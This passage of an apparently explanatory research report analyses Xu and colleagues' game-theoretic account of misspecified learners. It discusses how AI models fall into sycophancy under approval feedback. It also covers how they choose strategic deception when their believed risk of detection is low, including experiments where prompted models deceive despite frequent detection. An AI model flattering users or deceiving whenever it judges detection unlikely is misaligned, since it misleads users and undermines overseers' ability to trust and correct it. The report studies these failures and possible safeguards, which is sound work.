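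The general existence theorem guarantees a Berk–Nash equilibrium in this region, here the mix at the threshold, with 25 per cent sycophantic answers. Xu and colleagues describe the region as having no equilibrium, but that is true only of policies that always take the same action. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that a learner's actions can switch forever while their frequencies settle. According to Li and Oikonomou, Esponda and colleagues prove that the frequencies do settle when the belief is a single number and each mix of actions has a unique best fit. Both conditions hold here, so the assistant keeps switching but gives the honest answer three times in four. More generally, the answer with the higher approval rate is given more than half the time.

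Something similar happens to a shop in Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper. It sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so it earns 68 at the low price and only 20 at the high one. The shop assumes that demand is a straight line whose slope and intercept lie within certain limits, but the true line is outside them. When it charges 2, its best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would bring in 100. When it charges 10, the lines that fit predict at least 26 sales at the low price, which would bring in at least 52. In equilibrium it charges the high price one time in 36.

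Behavior is harder to predict when there are more actions. Li and Oikonomou construct an example with three actions in which even the frequencies never settle. They also show, under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time method can find even an approximate equilibrium in general. A language model chooses among very many responses, so it could behave in ways that don't match any of the four regions.

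### Ratings and comparisons

The one-number model is wrong only because its two predicted rates must add up to one, while the true rates need not. This can easily happen if users rate one answer at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But suppose raters see both answers and choose between them. One answer wins exactly when the other loses, so p_S + p_H = 1, and the formula gives

θ* = π(S)p_S + π(H)p_S = p_S,

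whatever the policy. The learner's model is then correct, and only the two regions with a single stable policy remain, apart from an exact tie. Direct comparisons between honest and sycophantic answers to the same prompt, the usual data for reward models, therefore do not produce this trap. Biased raters can still teach sycophancy through such comparisons, but the learner's past behaviour no longer matters.

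The analysis also assumes that the learner fits a model of its feedback and then does what is best under that model. Policy-gradient methods, which many developers use for reinforcement learning, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. For a policy with only these two actions, the average update shifts the policy towards honesty in proportion to

π(S)π(H)(p_H − p_S).

This is positive whenever p_H > p_S, although it is small when honest answers are rare. With p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.9, such a method would slowly move away from the sycophantic policy if it trained directly on user approval. It could still reach the trap if it instead optimised a reward model that has the wrong form and that developers keep refitting to ratings of the policy's own answers.

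### Data with half of each answer

Xu and colleagues analyse learners that generate their own data. A fixed data set can behave differently, as a short calculation shows, which is this report's own. If half of the answers in the data are sycophantic and half are honest,

θ* = ½p_S + ½(1 − p_H) = ½ + ½(p_S − p_H).

θ* is below 0.5 exactly when p_H > p_S. With balanced data, the one-number learner therefore makes the same choice as a learner that knows both rates, in all four regions. Its predicted rates are still wrong, at 35 and 65 per cent in the example instead of 60 and 90. But the predicted advantage of honesty, (1 − θ*) − θ*, equals the true advantage, p_H − p_S, which is 30 points in the example. A policy with a KL penalty depends only on differences in reward, so it would also be correct if its reward is the approval rate.

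Data from a learner's own improving policy can be better than a fixed data set if the learner's model is correct, as on-policy DPO showed. With the wrong model here, the learner's own data can preserve the error, while an even mix removes it. If the learner later goes back to its own data, it stays on the honest side of the threshold, where the balanced data left it, when both approval rates are above 0.5 and honesty has the higher one. When both rates are below 0.5, it soon switches again, so the developer has to maintain the balance.

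A developer who can't collect balanced data can reweight the data they have. In the record with 100 corrections and 900 agreements, giving each correction nine times the weight of an agreement has the same effect as an even mix. Reweighting is impossible if the learner never corrects anyone.

The right balance of responses in the data also depends on what the model gets wrong. Suppose the assistant can agree politely, agree enthusiastically or correct the user. Users approve 60 per cent of either kind of agreement and 65 per cent of corrections, but the learner assumes an approval rate of θ for both kinds of agreement and 1 − θ for corrections. If the data contains equal shares of the three responses, θ* is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.35)/3 ≈ 0.52, and the learner chooses to agree. If corrections made up half of the data, it would choose to correct the user. A developer therefore has to know which responses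 the model treats as opposites, which is hard to find out for a neural network.

### Six language models in a simulated approval game

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Each model received questions that contained a mistake, such as the claim that the earth is flat, and chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. It then scored 1 with probability p_S or p_H, and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues prompted each model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check the history for what the environment rewarded.

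The researchers tried a 10 × 10 grid of approval rates. At each point they ran 10 episodes of 50 steps and measured behaviour over the last 10 steps. The prompt included a history of the 10 most recent steps. Including the deception experiment, the study had over 30,000 episodes and 1.5 million interactions.

The results broadly matched the four regions. When p_H was high and p_S was low, the median rate of sycophancy was near zero in all six models. When p_H was low and p_S was high, the models were almost always sycophantic. When both were high, the results varied widely, as expected if either policy can become stable. When both were low, the models switched answers most often.

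The experiment did not change any model's weights, so the results describe how models respond to a history in their prompt. Xu and colleagues justify this design with research that treats learning from a prompt as approximate Bayesian inference. They did not test whether reinforcement learning produces the same regions.

They also conclude that the results rule out a standard equilibrium with correct beliefs. But a learner with the correct type of model could produce a similar pattern if it had a short memory and did not explore. Suppose it estimates a separate approval rate for each answer, starts with a guess of 50 per cent for both, always gives the answer with the higher estimate, and forgets everything older than 10 steps. When both true rates are high, it tends to stick with the answer it tried first, because the estimate for that answer stays above 50 per cent. When both are low, it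 abandons each answer in turn, returning to the other once it has forgotten that answer's poor results. The boundaries are again near 0.5, but here they come from the initial guess.

The short memory also weakens the trap. At p_S = 0.6, users approve four or fewer out of ten sycophantic answers 17 per cent of the time, and a learner that has one number and remembers only those ten answers would then try answering honestly. With a long memory, such runs of low approval average out and the learner stays sycophantic.

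A fixed history that contains both kinds of answer would distinguish the two explanations. For example, researchers could show a model 90 sycophantic answers with 54 approvals and 10 honest answers with 9 approvals. A learner with one number would continue to agree with the user, while a learner with a separate approval rate for each kind of answer would switch to honesty.

### Deception and the believed risk of detection

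Xu and colleagues use another model for strategic deception. The agent can take an honest action worth 10 or attempt a deception, which is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone detects it. The deception is worth more than honesty only if the risk of detection is below

(100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45.

The agent knows these payoffs but can only believe that the risk of getting caught lies within a certain range. If it tries the deception often enough, it settles on the value in that range closest to the true risk. Suppose the true risk is 0.8, which makes the deception worth −60 on average, but the agent cannot believe in a risk above 0.1. It settles on 0.1, values the deception at 80, and keeps deceiving however often it gets caught.

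The researchers gave the six models system prompts that described three ranges and varied the true risk from 0 to 1.

| Believed risk | Prediction when the true risk is above 0.45 | Rate of deception in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Always deceives | Near 100% at every true risk |
| 10% to 60% | Honesty is stable, but deception is still rationalisable | Intermediate, and lower when the true risk is higher |
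| Above 90% | Always honest | Near zero at every true risk |

An agent with the middle range can stay honest without ever testing the risk. Its honesty then depends on a pessimistic belief about the risk, but an optimistic belief would fit its data equally well, so deception remains rationalisable. If the true risk is above 0.45, however, an agent that acts on the optimistic belief will learn that the risk is too high for deception to be worthwhile. If it remembers this, it stops deceiving permanently. The intermediate rates in the experiment may therefore be partly due to the history covering only 10 steps.

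The results for the two extreme ranges provide little evidence about learning, because the prompts dictated the agents' beliefs. The overconfident agent's prompt told it that the risk was below 10 per cent and that it rarely updated this belief, even after failures. The pessimistic agent's prompt also told it that safety was its highest priority, which changes the agent's goal as well as its estimate of the risk. The experiment shows that models follow such instructions for 50 steps despite contrary evidence, but not that training gives a model a range of beliefs that experience cannot change.

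### Changing what the learner can believe

A developer could change the feedback instead of the learner's model. In the sycophancy example, reducing p_S from 0.6 to below 0.5 makes honesty the only stable policy. Xu and colleagues consider this fix brittle because sycophancy becomes possible again in any context where users approve more than half of sycophantic answers. Li and Oikonomou find a related difficulty in designing payments for workers with wrong beliefs, where even slight misspecification can greatly reduce the employer's earnings from the best contract.

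Xu and colleagues prefer to change the set of models the learner can represent, so that no belief it can hold justifies an unsafe action. They suggest adding a separate module for estimating risk whose output cannot fall below a set minimum, including more examples of failure and caution in the pretraining data, and removing the circuits that represent dangerous beliefs. They do not test any of these on a trained network.

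A minimum on believed risk is a deliberate misspecification, and it has two weaknesses in the deception model. First, the agent rejects good actions along with bad ones. Suppose an honest project yields 100 but has a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 98, but an agent with a minimum of 0.5 values it at 0 and takes the safe 10 instead. Second, the protection depends on the payoffs. If a successful deception yielded 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would rise from 0.45 to 0.9, and an agent with the same minimum could deceive again.

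The sycophancy model needs the opposite change, a larger set of models. If the reward model is the logistic regression with one feature, adding a constant term gives it two free parameters, enough to fit both approval rates exactly. The learner then chooses honesty whenever it has good estimates of both rates and p_H is higher. But if users approve of flattery more often, a more accurate model of their approval makes the learner more reliably sycophantic.

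The larger model also creates a new need for exploration. Xu and colleagues compare their learner with one that already has correct beliefs, not just the correct type of model. A learner with two separate rates that has only ever agreed with users knows nothing about how they would react to corrections. It can believe that they would reject every one, so sycophancy is rationalisable for any positive p_S, even where the one-number learner is sure to become honest. Xu and colleagues define a system as safe only if no unsafe action is rationalisable, so the larger model on its own would fail their definition for every positive p_S.

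Regular corrections solve this problem. If the assistant corrects 5 per cent of users at p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.9, then after 1,000 interactions it will have made 50 corrections and received about 45 approvals for them, and a learner with two rates will switch to honesty. With the same data, the one-number learner has a θ* of 0.575 and keeps agreeing.
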